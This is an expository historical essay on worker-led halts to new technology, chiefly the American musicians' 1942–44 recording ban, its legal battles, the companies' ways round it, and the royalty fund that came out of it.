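# Labor-Led Moratoria on New Technologies and What They Achieved

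## What a labor moratorium is and how to judge one

In a labor-led moratorium, workers halt the making, use or handling of a technology by collectively withholding their labor. For example, musicians can refuse to make recordings, compositors can refuse to use a typesetting machine, and dockworkers can refuse to handle containers that other people packed. The halt can last only as long as the employer needs the workers who are refusing.

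The main cases are the American recording ban of 1942–44, the disputes over cargo handling on the West Coast and on the East and Gulf Coasts, the typographers' resistance in newspaper composing rooms, the union bans that led to public inquiries or laws, and the strikes over AI since 2023. Machine breaking serves as an older comparison. In each case it is uncertain whether a temporary refusal had a lasting effect, and the same uncertainty applies to proposals to pause AI.

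Unions seldom refuse new technology. Dowrick and Spencer (1994), in *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, cite a 1984 survey of 775 British plants in which 6% of union representatives were strongly resistant to technical change, 27% were slightly resistant, and the other two-thirds were in favor. Peitchinis, in *The Attitude of Trade Unions Towards Technological Changes*, also concluded that unions generally do not oppose new technology. The known halts are therefore a skewed sample, drawn from trades that had much to lose and some power to refuse.

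### How it differs from other stoppages

Workers withhold their labor in a moratorium, as they do in an ordinary pay strike, but a moratorium holds up new technology, whereas in a pay strike the equipment is incidental. Some strikes are borderline cases. On January 7, 2016, dockworkers shut the Port of Rotterdam for 24 hours to protest the operators' automation plans, and they struck several more times that year. Parker (2022) reports in *Adapt or Resist?* that in July they let the plans go ahead in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. A strike like this is plainly about technology, but it stops the old equipment along with the new, so it counts as a moratorium only to the extent that it delays the new equipment.

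Sabotage damages or disables the machine. A few people can do it at night without the support of their trade, and the owner can respond by repairing the machine and calling the police. Withholding labor requires many workers to take part, but it leaves the machine intact, so a settlement can end the halt the same day.

Governments halt technologies by law, as California did in 1976 when it barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Such a law binds every firm in the territory, while workers can bind only the employers who need their labor.

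Scientists have also agreed to stop work. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they had met to consider the hazards. This resembled a strike in that the scientists withheld their own labor, but they sought no terms from an employer, and the pressure on anyone tempted to carry on came from the opinion of other scientists.

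### What gives a refusal its force

Leverage is the loss workers can impose by refusing, and it depends on how hard they are to replace or bypass. American theater musicians quickly lost theirs in the late 1920s. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) reports that a 15-piece orchestra at $60 a week per player cost a theater $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large house cost at most $15,000, less than four months of those wages. Theaters employed 22,000 musicians in 1926 and about 5,000 in the years after 1930. By 1931 Joseph Weber, president of the American Federation of Musicians, conceded that the union could no longer strike successfully, since a strike would not have closed a single theater.

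Some of the union's locals had wanted to stop the technology by refusing to record music for films. Weber opposed them because he expected the studios to offer guaranteed annual salaries to players who would leave the union, and he thought many would accept. He was worried about coverage, the share of the people able to do the work who take part in the refusal. James Petrillo, who then led the Chicago local, was already making a different argument in 1929. Unlike most displaced workers, musicians were helping to make what replaced them, and Petrillo held that this gave them a right to protect themselves. It also meant that their leverage was now in the studio rather than the theater pit.

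Even a refusal with full coverage may take a long time to hurt an employer that has a stockpile, meaning output made before a halt and released during it. Employers can stockpile recordings, for example, but not the unloading of a ship.

### The vocabulary of labor law

*Collective bargaining* is negotiation between an employer and a union representing a group of workers. It normally ends in a written contract with an expiry date. Killingsworth (1962), in *Industrial Relations and Automation*, noted that virtually all contracts in the big American mass-production industries contained a no-strike clause. Workers who refuse to use a new machine while such a clause is in force breach their contract, which is one reason so many halts begin when a contract expires.

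During the contract, disputes about its meaning usually go to *arbitration*, in which a neutral outsider makes a ruling that both sides have agreed in advance to accept. Arbitration can restrain an employer without a stoppage. Killingsworth describes a rubber plant that tried to create a new "Instrument Repair" job, combining work from several skilled trades, to look after its automatic equipment. The union objected, and the arbitrator ruled that the contract, as both sides had read it for years, barred the company from creating the job on its own.

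In a *closed shop* the employer agrees to hire only union members, which greatly increases coverage. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which also restricted employer payments to unions, outlawed the closed shop in the US.

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and disobeying it can be punished as contempt. Taft-Hartley allows the president to seek an injunction suspending a strike for up to 80 days if the strike threatens national health or safety. Leslie (1960), in *The Impact of Technological Advances Upon Union-Management Relations in the Electrical Industry*, counted two uses of this power within two months in 1959, one against steelworkers and one against longshoremen. Both strikes involved disputes over work rules and new methods.

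In a *secondary boycott*, workers put pressure on one employer by refusing to deal with another that does business with it. Taft-Hartley restricted these too, and the restriction most affects workers who refuse to handle a product, since the product often comes from another company. In 1967 the US Supreme Court held that carpenters could lawfully refuse to hang factory-finished doors because they were preserving work they had traditionally done for their own employer. The refusal would have been unlawful if their aim had been to injure the door makers.

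### Slichter's classification

In *Union Policies and Industrial Management* (1941), the Harvard labor economist Sumner Slichter sorted union responses to new technology into obstruction, competition and control.

Obstruction means trying to keep the machine out, and a moratorium is its plainest form. Competition means helping the old method survive against the new one, for instance by accepting lower rates for handwork. Control means letting the machine in and focusing on who runs it and how many people it displaces. The typographers' rule of 1889, which Barnett (1926) reprints in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, is an example of control. It required that wherever an office used typesetting machines, "practical printers shall be employed to run them."

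The successor volume, *The Impact of Collective Bargaining on Management* (Slichter, Healy and Livernash, 1960), added willing acceptance and adjustment to the scheme. Adjustment overlaps with control, and in practice it mostly means bargaining over the consequences of a change the employer has already decided on. American contracts moved toward adjustment. The National Academies' *Technological Change and the Work Environment* cites a 1986 analysis of 400 union contracts, in which 25% had clauses on new technology, compared with under 10% in a similar sample from 1961. The clauses were modest, with 15% of the contracts requiring the employer to notify or consult the union beforehand and about 6% requiring retraining for displaced workers.

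Dowrick and Spencer argue that whether a union obstructs a new technology or adjusts to it depends on the elasticity of demand for labor, *ε*, which is the percentage by which demand for labor grows when its price falls by 1%. If wages are fixed and a new machine lets each worker do 1% more, the labor in each unit of output becomes about 1% cheaper, so the firm sells more and wants about *ε*% more work done. But it needs about 1% fewer people to do any given amount of work, so employment changes by roughly (*ε* − 1)%. Employment therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, a machine that raises output per worker by 10% cuts jobs by about 5%.

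A union in a single firm may face a high elasticity, because its employer may take business from rivals. A union covering the whole industry can't gain jobs this way, since its members already include the rivals' workers. Dowrick and Spencer cite a review in which six of eight industry-level estimates were below 0.5. They conclude that opposition is most likely from industry-wide or craft unions that care more about jobs than wages, in industries with little competition.

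Parker emphasizes who belongs to the union. A craft union organizes a single occupation, so a machine aimed at that occupation threatens nearly every member. An industrial union organizes everyone at the plant, and most of them may gain from a more profitable employer while a minority lose their jobs. Parker supports this with two American cases from 1950 to 1975, which makes it hard to separate the effect of union structure from the other differences between them. Killingsworth had already noticed that skilled tradesmen in the big industrial unions defended the boundaries of their jobs much as craft unions did, which complicates Parker's distinction. Killingsworth attributed this largely to the job itself, arguing that a worker who has spent years learning a trade, and has no right to move to another of equal pay, will resist under either kind of union.

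Slichter's labels describe policies, and a union can go through several in one dispute. When small computers took over the work of navigators on some overseas flights, the navigators' union threatened to strike. The threat was obstructive, but by Killingsworth's account the only real issue was how much severance pay the navigators would get. The settlement was generous, and the union did not strike.

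### Five questions

To judge a halt, then, one has to look past the policy to the result. Five questions do most of the work.

1. What did the workers stop?
2. For how long?
3. What did they win?
4. Did the terms limit the technology, or only pay for it?
5. Who enforced the terms, and for how long?

The length of a halt is easy to find but can be a misleading measure of delay, which is how much later a technology is adopted than it would have been without the refusal. Workers could strike for two years against a machine that nobody was ready to install and delay nothing, whereas a short strike may delay adoption a great deal by frightening off other employers.

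Workers' gains from a moratorium take a few standard forms. One is compensation, which is money or job security given to workers in return for accepting the technology. It can be a job guarantee, a promise that named workers will keep their job or income after the technology arrives. Employers can often afford this because of attrition, the shrinking of a workforce by not replacing people who retire or leave. Compensation can also come through a royalty fund, which employers pay into for each unit the technology produces or handles.

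Staffing rules are harder to classify. These contract terms fix how many workers, or which ones, must be used with a machine. When jets arrived, several airlines tried to satisfy both the pilots' and the flight engineers' unions by putting a fourth person in the cockpit. A staffing rule shapes how the technology works if the extra person checks the machine or can overrule it. If that person has nothing to do, the rule is an awkward way to pay a wage, though it still makes the machine more expensive to use and may slow its spread.

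Durable governance means enforceable rules or institutions that shape how a technology is used and outlast the dispute that produced them. National Nurses United, an American union listed in the Luddite Lab's *Case studies* of workplace campaigns over AI, fights to include a committee controlled by registered nurses in every contract. Such a committee could qualify if the contract gives it powers that management cannot ignore and later contracts preserve it. However, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971), a catalogue of negotiated responses to new methods, warned that settling one problem does not necessarily bring lasting industrial peace.

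An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A hospital group buys machines that read tissue slides, and nearly all of its 300 laboratory technicians refuse to run them. The machines stand idle for nine weeks, but the supplier's software was going to be four weeks late anyway, so the refusal adds five weeks of delay. The group then pays each technician $12,000 and guarantees all 300 jobs for five years. In return, it may install as many machines as it likes and use them however it chooses.

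The technicians won $3.6 million and five years of security, which an arbitrator will enforce if the group breaks the agreement, so the strike succeeded as compensation. But the settlement doesn't specify which slides a machine may read alone or who is responsible for a missed tumor, and it leaves nothing to enforce after five years. It therefore failed as governance from the day it was signed. If the technicians had taken half the money and a permanent rule that one of them must confirm every diagnosis, the same nine-week strike might well have been a failure as compensation and a success as governance.

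## How the 1942–44 recording ban was imposed and held

American musicians stopped making records on August 1, 1942, without having told anyone what they wanted. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, made its first proposal to the record companies six months later, asking for a fee on every record to go into a fund that would reduce unemployment among musicians. The companies refused. Decca, one of the three largest, gave in 14 months into the ban, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 11, 1944. By then the union had also defied a federal board and President Roosevelt.

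### What records were doing to musicians

In the early 1920s musicians played on the radio for free because they wanted the publicity. Once the union's locals had set wage scales for the work, station managers found that they could often use records instead, and some passed the records off as live performances. Leiter reports that music came to fill nearly three-quarters of radio time and that less than half of that music was live. Many of the country's more than half a million jukeboxes were in places too small to have hired a band, but Leiter infers that jukeboxes put hundreds of musicians out of work, including many in the two- and three-piece bands of small towns.

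Nobody established how many jobs records had taken in total. James Petrillo, the union's president since June 1940, claimed that recording was ruining the jobs of 60% of its members, according to a 1942 press report quoted in *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016). The National Association of Broadcasters, the radio stations' trade body, disputed this in *Petrillo Hearing Before Senate Sub-Committee* (1943), a bulletin of hostile commentary and excerpts from Petrillo's testimony. It pointed out that the union had gained 20,000 members in the decade when commercial radio grew most. Petrillo's best evidence was that 201 stations took network programs and had no musicians on the payroll. That shows stations could manage without musicians, but not that they had dismissed any. A government panel later concluded that broadcasting had not displaced live music, a conclusion the union never accepted.

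The union first tried to control what buyers did with a record. Companies printed notices on the labels limiting the discs to home use, and in 1937 Pennsylvania's supreme court held that such a notice bound a radio station. The bandleader Paul Whiteman and his record company lost a similar case in New York, *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1940). Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit was willing to assume that a conductor had a property right in a performance. But copyright is only a power to stop other people copying, and the station had only bought a disc and played it. Hand held that any right Whiteman had in the performance ended with the sale of the record, and that a notice on the label could not preserve it. If performers deserved relief, Congress would have to extend copyright to them. The US Supreme Court, to which Mars mistakenly attributes the ruling, declined to review it.

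The union had briefly succeeded in bargaining directly with radio. In 1937 Joseph Weber, Petrillo's predecessor, threatened a national radio strike. After 14 weeks of talks, the networks and their affiliates agreed to add $2 million a year to the $3.5 million they were already spending on musicians. The Justice Department then advised that such agreements were illegal, and the parties let them lapse in 1940.

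Musicians could now control a record only in the recording studio. Petrillo would have preferred a partial halt. He told the union's 1942 convention that recording could continue if the industry gave assurances that the discs would be used only in homes or by the armed forces. But after the Whiteman ruling, no company could restrict how buyers used its records, so the union had to stop making records for everyone to keep new ones from radio stations. By Leiter's figures, households bought about 80% of records, jukebox operators 19% and radio stations 1%.

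### Closing the gaps beforehand

Petrillo had already tried a ban on a small scale. In December 1936, as head of the Chicago local, he announced that from February 1 its members would make no recordings without special permission. He conceded that the work might move to other cities, but argued that "someone had to start the move." The Chicago ban lasted 18 months and cost his members about a quarter of a million dollars in wages. Its main effect was inside the union, where it pushed the more cautious Weber into the talks with the radio networks. It also left little doubt that a serious ban would have to be national.

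By 1942 the American Federation of Musicians could start a recording ban by letting record companies' licenses expire. It had licensed the companies since 1938, they had agreed to hire only union members, and no member could work for a company without a license. The union's bylaws also let its president, James Petrillo, issue orders binding on every member and local. On June 25, 1942, Petrillo notified the companies that their licenses would expire on July 31 and that members would not record after that date.

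When Petrillo took office, two groups of players could have undermined a ban. Star soloists such as concert violinists belonged to a rival body, the American Guild of Musical Artists, and the Boston Symphony Orchestra was not unionized at all. Within two weeks of his election, Petrillo began pressuring the orchestra, one of RCA Victor's more important recording artists. He threatened RCA Victor's license, and the company stopped recording the orchestra. The networks had already dropped its broadcasts under a similar threat. As soloists moved into his union, he also refused the violinists Efrem Zimbalist and Joseph Szigeti permission to appear with the orchestra. Concert halls that booked it risked being blacklisted by the union.

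The orchestra relied on donors to cover its deficit. Its largest contributor, Ernest Dane, who was also president of the trustees and the firmest opponent of the union, died in April 1942. The trustees signed with the union that November, after Petrillo changed a union rule so that symphony orchestras could hire players from anywhere in the country. The ban had begun three months earlier, but the delay in signing made little difference because RCA Victor had dropped the orchestra in 1940.

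Petrillo told a Senate subcommittee in January 1943 that every professional musician in the US and Canada belonged to the union. When Senator Ernest McFarland asked whether he had to stop all recording to achieve his purpose, Petrillo said yes. Such complete coverage is rare, and it was easier to keep because so few members lost income from the ban. Musicians still played in dance halls, at concerts and on live radio, so a member who never recorded lost nothing by supporting it. Petrillo openly told the senators that the union was "using Whiteman as a club" to find work for its unemployed.

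According to Leiter, the well-known bands and soloists who lost money made very few complaints. But the leading symphony orchestras asked the union to lift the ban. The union refused, although it admitted that their records displaced nobody. In 1943, however, it paid more than $100,000 in wages to 20 of them for nearly 80 free concerts in smaller towns.

### The government fails to stop it

On July 28, Elmer Davis, head of the Office of War Information, asked Petrillo on behalf of the armed services and several other departments to withdraw the notice. Petrillo refused, but offered to let members record for the armed forces or at the president's request. For the first month of the ban, he also allowed recordings that radio stations would use once and destroy. His lawyers then warned that favoring one kind of recording might be illegal, and he stopped those too.

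The public was firmly against Petrillo. In a Gallup poll at the end of the summer, 73% wanted the government to take legal action to stop him and 12% did not. The *New Republic*, quoted by Mars, called the ban "one of the flattest attempts to halt technological progress" in union history. Petrillo blamed a publicity campaign on which he said the broadcasters had spent $1.5 million. The broadcasters replied that the press had condemned him before they did anything. Leiter adds that many newspapers owned or controlled radio stations, though this can hardly explain such a lopsided poll.

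The Justice Department sued under the antitrust laws. It argued that the union was destroying legitimate businesses, among them jukebox operators and small radio stations that employed no musicians, and that this had nothing to do with terms of employment. The second claim mattered because the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts from issuing injunctions against peaceful refusals to work in a labor dispute.

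In *United States v. American Federation of Musicians* (1942), Judge Barnes of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled for the union. Barnes saw the dispute as one over whether union members would make all the music or only part of it, with records and amateurs supplying the rest. He considered this a demand for a closed shop, defined broadly enough to include one that "excludes not only non-union workers but also machines." He reasoned that a closed shop was a condition of employment, so this was a labor dispute and the court could not issue an injunction. The Supreme Court upheld the result in a single sentence in *U.S. v. American Federation of Musicians* (1943). The Justice Department dropped a second suit that April.

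Under this reading, the law protected a strike against a machine as fully as a strike over pay. But the union could still lose in Congress, and Petrillo's appearance before the Senate subcommittee showed how vulnerable he was there. Senator Burton Wheeler repeatedly asked him what he wanted and from whom. "We want more work," Petrillo said. He first said the record companies should provide it, and when Wheeler asked how, he said that was up to them. Then he suggested that the 201 stations without musicians should hire some. He admitted that he had made no demands before calling the ban or since.

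The broadcasters chose these excerpts to embarrass him, but he did offer an explanation. He said that Thurman Arnold, the government's antitrust chief, treated anything the union put in writing as an illegal secondary boycott, and that the union had already lost the radio agreements because of the threat of prosecution. He also defended the ban with his argument from 1929 that musicians were making what replaced them. He told the senators that an iceman with a hand in making the refrigerator would have refused to make it.

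Wheeler warned that if the union meant to stop recording for good, Congress would legislate it out of business. Petrillo said he had no such plan and promised to put his demands in writing. In February, the union proposed a fee on each record. By then, if not earlier, it was using the ban to get paid for recordings rather than to abolish them.

### Ways round the ban

The companies had prepared for the ban by stockpiling recordings. A retrospective in the jazz magazine DownBeat (2022) describes marathon sessions in May, June and July 1942, and estimates that the stockpile had a useful life of about six months. Some recordings lasted longer. The bandleader Harry James recorded "I've Heard That Song Before" on the final day before the ban, and it became a big hit the following spring. But the popular record business depended on new songs, and the stockpile could not include any written after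 July 1942.

Reissues of old records filled some of the gap left by the ban. In 1943 Columbia reissued "All or Nothing at All," which Harry James's band had recorded in 1939 with Frank Sinatra, then little known. The record sold a million copies, after selling fewer than 8,000 on its first release. When the film *Casablanca* revived the 1931 song "As Time Goes By," no one, including the film's singer, could record it with a band, so RCA Victor reissued Rudy Vallee's original 1931 version.

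The ban's most serious weakness was that it did not cover singers, because the union admitted only instrumentalists. Decca asked Petrillo whether Bing Crosby could record with a choir, and he agreed. On July 2, 1943, Crosby recorded "Sunday, Monday or Always" without instruments, and it was a hit. Sinatra, Perry Como and Dick Haymes also recorded with choirs in place of orchestras. Petrillo then objected, above all to voices imitating instruments, and warned the leading singers that the union would eventually take account of what they had done during the ban. The singers had good reason to take this seriously if they hoped to work with a band again, and they stopped recording with choirs.

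The other evasions were minor. Companies recorded harmonicas, ocarinas and one-man bands, which the union's rules did not yet cover, but these records sold poorly. A few bootlegs appeared under invented names such as Hal Goodman and Peter Piper.

Imports could have damaged the ban far more, because Britain had its own record industry and excellent dance bands. The British Musicians' Union prevented this by blocking record exports to the US and Canada until the Americans had settled. Martin Block, who presented a popular record program on the New York station WNEW, got round the embargo by having a friend in England send him British recordings of American tunes. He stopped playing them after the station's musicians held a brief strike. Some records still came in from Cuba and Mexico, although Puerto Rican musicians joined the ban and said that Cuban and Argentine players had too.

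### The shellac shortage

These evasions gave the companies something to sell, but for much of the ban they could not have pressed many more records anyway. Shellac normally made up about a fifth of the material in a disc and came only from India. Little arrived during the war, and the government rationed it. Vinylite, the one satisfactory substitute, cost too much. Manufacturers melted down old records, which raised costs and lowered quality, and output fell.

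Demand did not fall with it. Americans had bought 127 million records in 1941, according to the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, and the war economy increased their appetite for popular music. A company in this position loses little without new recordings if it can use its shellac ration for stockpiled and reissued ones. The shortage therefore reduced the musicians' leverage early in the ban, and probably helps explain why the companies could take so long over the union's proposal.

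By the fall of 1944 the War Production Board had raised the shellac quotas substantially, so the companies could press more records again. Those with new songs were best placed to benefit. RCA Victor and Columbia had no new songs, so they now lost much more by continuing to refuse the union's terms. Petrillo had not planned for this when he called the ban, and he had no control over the shellac supply.

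Shellac was still scarce when Decca settled a year earlier, so the companies' ownership better explains why it settled first. Decca depended on record sales. RCA Victor and Columbia belonged to the Radio Corporation of America and the Columbia Broadcasting System, whose thriving radio networks could support them through a long dispute. The two companies also had a reason to resist, since a union that won a fee on records might next demand one from their owners' networks.

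### Decca settles and two companies hold out

After the talks of early 1943 failed, the companies appealed to federal mediators, and in July the case reached the National War Labor Board, the agency that settled wartime labor disputes. The union argued that the board had no authority because there was no labor dispute, although it had won its antitrust case by arguing that there was one. The board took the case anyway and appointed a panel of three, which heard the parties on 15 days between September and November.

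Decca signed while the hearings were under way, on September 30, 1943, according to the *Synopsis of the Recording Controversy* in the union's journal, International Musician (1944). It agreed to pay the union for each record on top of the players' wages, which the other companies had refused to do. More than 20 other firms had signed by the time International Musician (1943) published a list in November, including Capitol and small jazz labels such as Blue Note, Commodore and Savoy. Petrillo reported in the same issue that RCA Victor and Columbia had refused on principle to give money directly to a union.

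It is unclear how much of the market had settled with the union. When Decca signed, Time reported that it made half of all US records, but a year later the magazine put RCA Victor and Columbia's combined share at two-thirds. These figures are hard to reconcile, since Decca's share should have grown while its main rivals could not record. By either figure, RCA Victor and Columbia, which had not settled, had a lot of business to lose.

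In March 1944 the panel recommended that the board order the musicians back to work and approve no royalty. In June the board ordered them to return at once, but it rejected the panel's advice on royalties and told the two companies to negotiate how much they should pay into a fund. This was a considerable success for the union, since a federal agency had now endorsed the principle of payment. Petrillo still refused the order because he wanted the two companies to sign what the others had signed before anyone played for them.

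The board could not make musicians play, and the case went up through two wartime administrators to the president. On October 4 Roosevelt telegraphed Petrillo, asking him to comply. In 1942 Petrillo had said publicly that he would lift the ban if the president asked. He now replied that he had made that offer before any company had signed, and that he would not give the last two companies better terms.

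Roosevelt had already weakened his request by saying he would not seize the industry, because the ban was not unduly hindering the war. *Election 1944*, a set of newspaper columns (Perkins, 1944), cites a senior official who expected the public to blame Roosevelt more than Petrillo, since the telegram included no means of enforcement. With the election a month away, some Republicans complained that the president had sent troops against stubborn employers but only a polite note to a stubborn union. Roosevelt said he would look into the law but did nothing further.

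Competition ended the ban after the government had failed to do so. Decca was recording almost all the new songs and had few rivals in popular music for most of 1944. Many of the country's best-known performers had exclusive contracts with RCA Victor or Columbia, so the year's hits went to others. *DownBeat* recounts that the bandleader Tommy Dorsey, furious with RCA Victor, was talking to Decca about a move. Although the union had called the ban, Decca had shown that a company could resume recording by signing with the union, so artists had reason to blame the companies that refused.

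The union encouraged them. In June 1944 its convention resolved that every employment contract a member entered into should include a new clause freeing the member to work for anyone else whenever a union strike or ban prevented work under the contract. The contract would be treated as including the clause even if the employer left it out. The rule probably could not release a star who had signed years earlier, but it made exclusive contracts much less secure. Then the violinist Jascha Heifetz ended a long exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor and signed a non-exclusive contract with Decca. Leiter considers the fear of more such departures the most important reason the two companies gave in.

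RCA Victor and Columbia signed on Saturday, November 11, 1944. The trade paper Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that RCA Victor was recording again at 1:43 the next afternoon. Holding out had left the two companies with a worse contract than Decca's, because under theirs, if the union struck either one again, its artists could also record for any company not involved in the dispute.

### Big bands and bebop

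Histories of popular music commonly claim that the ban ended the big band era. Mars argues that the lack of new recordings contributed to the bands' decline and their replacement by singers such as Sinatra and Crosby. The ban certainly helped singers in some ways. For a few months in 1943 they could record while bands could not, and Columbia gave Sinatra top billing instead of James when it reissued "All or Nothing at All."

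Bands still played every night on the radio and in dance halls during the ban, and from the fall of 1943 those free to work for Decca or Capitol could record again. They also had troubles that the union did not cause. By January 1943, 18% of the union's members were in the armed forces, and gasoline rationing made touring difficult. Singers had also started to take over before the ban, which probably sped up a change that was coming anyway. When Sinatra joined Dorsey's band in 1940, most numbers opened with a Dorsey solo, and by the time he left in 1942 his songs with the band opened with his voice.

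The other claim is that the ban hid the birth of bebop, the fast and harmonically complex jazz that Charlie Parker, Dizzy Gillespie and others developed in these years. *DownBeat* argues strongly that the music grew up out of the public's hearing and so came as a shock when records appeared in 1945. The Blue Moment's *The Day the Music Stopped* (2013) names the two greatest losses as Parker's time in Earl Hines's orchestra, from December 1942 to May 1943, and in Billy Eckstine's band, from April to August 1944. No recording exists of either stint.

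The most direct test comes from the musicologist Scott DeVeaux, who examined how record companies chose what to record. According to Indiana Public Media's *The 1942 Recording Ban and Today* (2007), he concluded in a later book, *The Birth of Bebop*, that companies short of shellac were very unlikely to use it for experimental jazz, with or without a ban, although they probably would have recorded the Hines orchestra.

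Parker's months with Hines all fell while no company could record a band, so it is reasonable to blame the ban for the lack of recordings from those months. Decca, Capitol, Savoy, Blue Note and many others had been free to record for months by the time he joined Eckstine. If nobody recorded him then, the reason was contracts, a shortage of shellac or taste, and the ban was at most an indirect cause.

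According to DeVeaux's *Bebop and the Recording Industry* (1988), the many independent companies that sprang up after the settlement provided good conditions for preserving and spreading bebop. Most were new firms whose founders had seen a gap in the market and accepted the union's terms early, according to Phil Schaap Jazz's *Coleman Hawkins 1943 44 Recordings*. While the largest companies were shut out, small labels could interest musicians and record shops that would otherwise have had little use for them. The ban prevented some important jazz recordings in 1943, but its uneven ending made others possible in 1944 and 1945.

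### What the companies agreed to pay

The contracts set up a royalty fund controlled by the union. Sources disagree about the fees. Leiter lists fees from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 record, and 2.5% of the price on more expensive records. *Motion Picture Herald*, at the time of the settlement, reported a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record and two cents on a $2 record. The Blue Moment gives a range of a quarter to half a cent.

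All three accounts give the same fee for the cheapest records. For the most expensive, Leiter's version is the most convincing because its five-cent fee on a $2 record equals 2.5% of the price, the rate for records above $2. If the fee on a $2 record had been two cents, it would have more than doubled as soon as the price rose above $2.

These fees were small for the companies. The fee on a 35-cent record was a quarter of a cent, about 0.7% of the price, so a million copies earned the fund $2,500. At that rate, which was the lowest, the 127 million records sold in 1941 would have produced about $317,500. *Time* reported estimates of $500,000 to $3 million a year for the whole industry, but the upper figure would have required either much higher sales or an average fee of more than two cents. The companies had fought for so long because of the principle and because of what the union might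 ask of their parent networks next.

The fund's stated purpose in most contracts was to promote musical culture by employing live musicians, and no more than 5% of the money could be spent on administration. Companies that rented libraries of recordings to radio stations paid 3% of their revenue from those rentals, but recordings meant for a single broadcast were exempt. The union also won the right to inspect the companies' books, which it needed to check how many records they had sold. About 600 companies eventually accepted these terms.

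Petrillo called the outcome the greatest victory in the history of the labor movement. The compensation was new in that employers were paying for their product's effect on a whole occupation, including people they had never hired. But the contracts did not limit how many records a company could make or where anyone could play them, and the union gained no direct control over jukeboxes. Radio stations, which Petrillo had named as his real target, paid nothing, and because record prices did not rise, the settlement did not affect them indirectly either. The disc jockeys he complained about could keep filling their programs with records.

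All the contracts were due to expire on December 31, 1947, and by then the Taft-Hartley Act had outlawed funds run by the union alone.

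## What happened to the musicians' royalty after 1944

American record companies still pay into a fund for live music, although the contracts that first required the payments expired almost 80 years ago. In that time Congress outlawed the fund's original form, the union stopped recording again to save it, and the musicians who made the records went to court over the money. Yet the fund has never achieved what Petrillo most wanted, a limit on how many records a radio station could play.

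### Spending the first $4.5 million

The fees went into the union's Recording and Transcription Fund. Transcriptions were discs made for radio stations. Petrillo and the presidents of three locals drew up a spending plan, which took effect in February 1947. In the first round, according to Leiter, each local received $10.43 for every member in good standing, except that the three largest got only $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. The locals used the money to hire their own members to give free concerts, and the national office had to approve every program.

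The companies had paid in more than $4.5 million by the end of 1947. By 1950 the union had spent almost all of it on nearly 19,000 performances at veterans' hospitals, schools and other institutions. Dances for teenagers were the most common kind and symphony concerts the rarest.

It is less clear how many jobs this created. The digitized text of Leiter's book garbles the figure, which could be 45,000 or 450,000 single engagements. The lower number would mean two or three players at each performance, earning as much as $100 apiece at a time when a three-hour recording session paid $41.25. The higher number would mean about 24 players earning $10 each, which is much more believable for a program that included bands, orchestras and parades. The union had about 216,000 members in 1947, so even the higher number gave the average member only about two engagements in three years.

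Many of those members had not lost a job to records. By one estimate that Leiter cites, only 32,400 of them made their living entirely from music. Some members complained that their locals hired favorites and passed over the unemployed. Leiter attributes many of these complaints to disgruntled individuals, but the formula had a similar fault, because it based each local's share on its number of members rather than on how much work they had lost.

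### Congress reacts

Critics worried that other unions would demand royalties too, and their criticism increased when John L. Lewis won a welfare fund for coal miners. The musicians replied that they, unlike miners, were making their own replacements, because a record can be played repeatedly while coal burns only once, but the public was not convinced.

By then Petrillo had also angered Congress over a children's orchestra. In July 1942, just before the recording ban, he made NBC cancel its broadcasts from the National Music Camp at Interlochen, Michigan, because the 160 young players were not union members. NBC filled the time with its own studio orchestra, without hiring anyone. In early 1944 Petrillo boasted to his members that no school orchestra had played on the networks in 1943, and that none would without the union's permission. The camp's founder, Joseph Maddy, sent the statement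 to the Senate. That year the union also began an 11-month strike to make a Minnesota station hire more musicians, which made it more enemies in Washington.

The Lea Act of April 1946 made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed, to pay for work nobody did, or to keep noncommercial educational programs off the air. The penalty was up to a year in prison, a $1,000 fine or both. The act also prohibited forcing broadcasters to pay for using records or to accept restrictions on their use, which ruled out the most direct way of limiting records on the air. According to Leiter, the act apparently did not cover the royalty fund, although nobody had tested the point in court.

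Petrillo challenged the law by demanding that WAAF, a Chicago station with three staff musicians, hire three more, and then calling the existing three out on strike. A district judge ruled the law unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed him by five votes to three in June 1947. The judge later acquitted Petrillo because the government had not proved that he tried to make the station hire unnecessary musicians. The law remained in force, and the union stopped collecting standby fees, which it had charged when stations broadcast amateurs or visiting bands. Over the following years, stations substantially reduced their musical staff.

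Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act, also passed in 1947, prohibited most employer payments to unions. It made an exception for welfare funds, but only if a written agreement set out their purpose, the employers and the union had an equal say in spending the money, and the money went solely to the paying companies' employees and their families. The musicians' fund did not qualify because the union ran it alone and most of the people it paid had never worked for a record company.

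### The second ban and the independent trustee

When the contracts expired, Petrillo called a second ban, which began on January 1, 1948. He had told the companies that his members would never record for them again, but he had made similar threats before, and few people took this one literally.

Sources disagree about what the companies wanted. The Music Performance Trust Fund's own history (2022) blames the strike on the companies' refusal to look for a legal way to continue the royalty. Leiter reports that company spokesmen told a House committee that January that they favored continuing it but that Taft-Hartley prevented them. If they did favor it, the companies had come to accept within four years a principle they had once resisted for 27 months, and the strike was mainly a dispute with Congress.

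The record companies were still in no hurry to settle. They had stockpiled enough recordings to release unheard music for several years, apart from newly written songs, and the largest companies would have lost money if the ban had ended at once. Unions in Britain, Mexico, Cuba, Chile and South Africa supported the Americans, but imports of foreign records and bootlegging both grew throughout the year. Some people in the industry talked of offering musicians long-term contracts to persuade them to record despite the risk of expulsion from the union. Petrillo therefore had less leverage than in 1944, when Decca's new records were drawing business away from the companies that held out.

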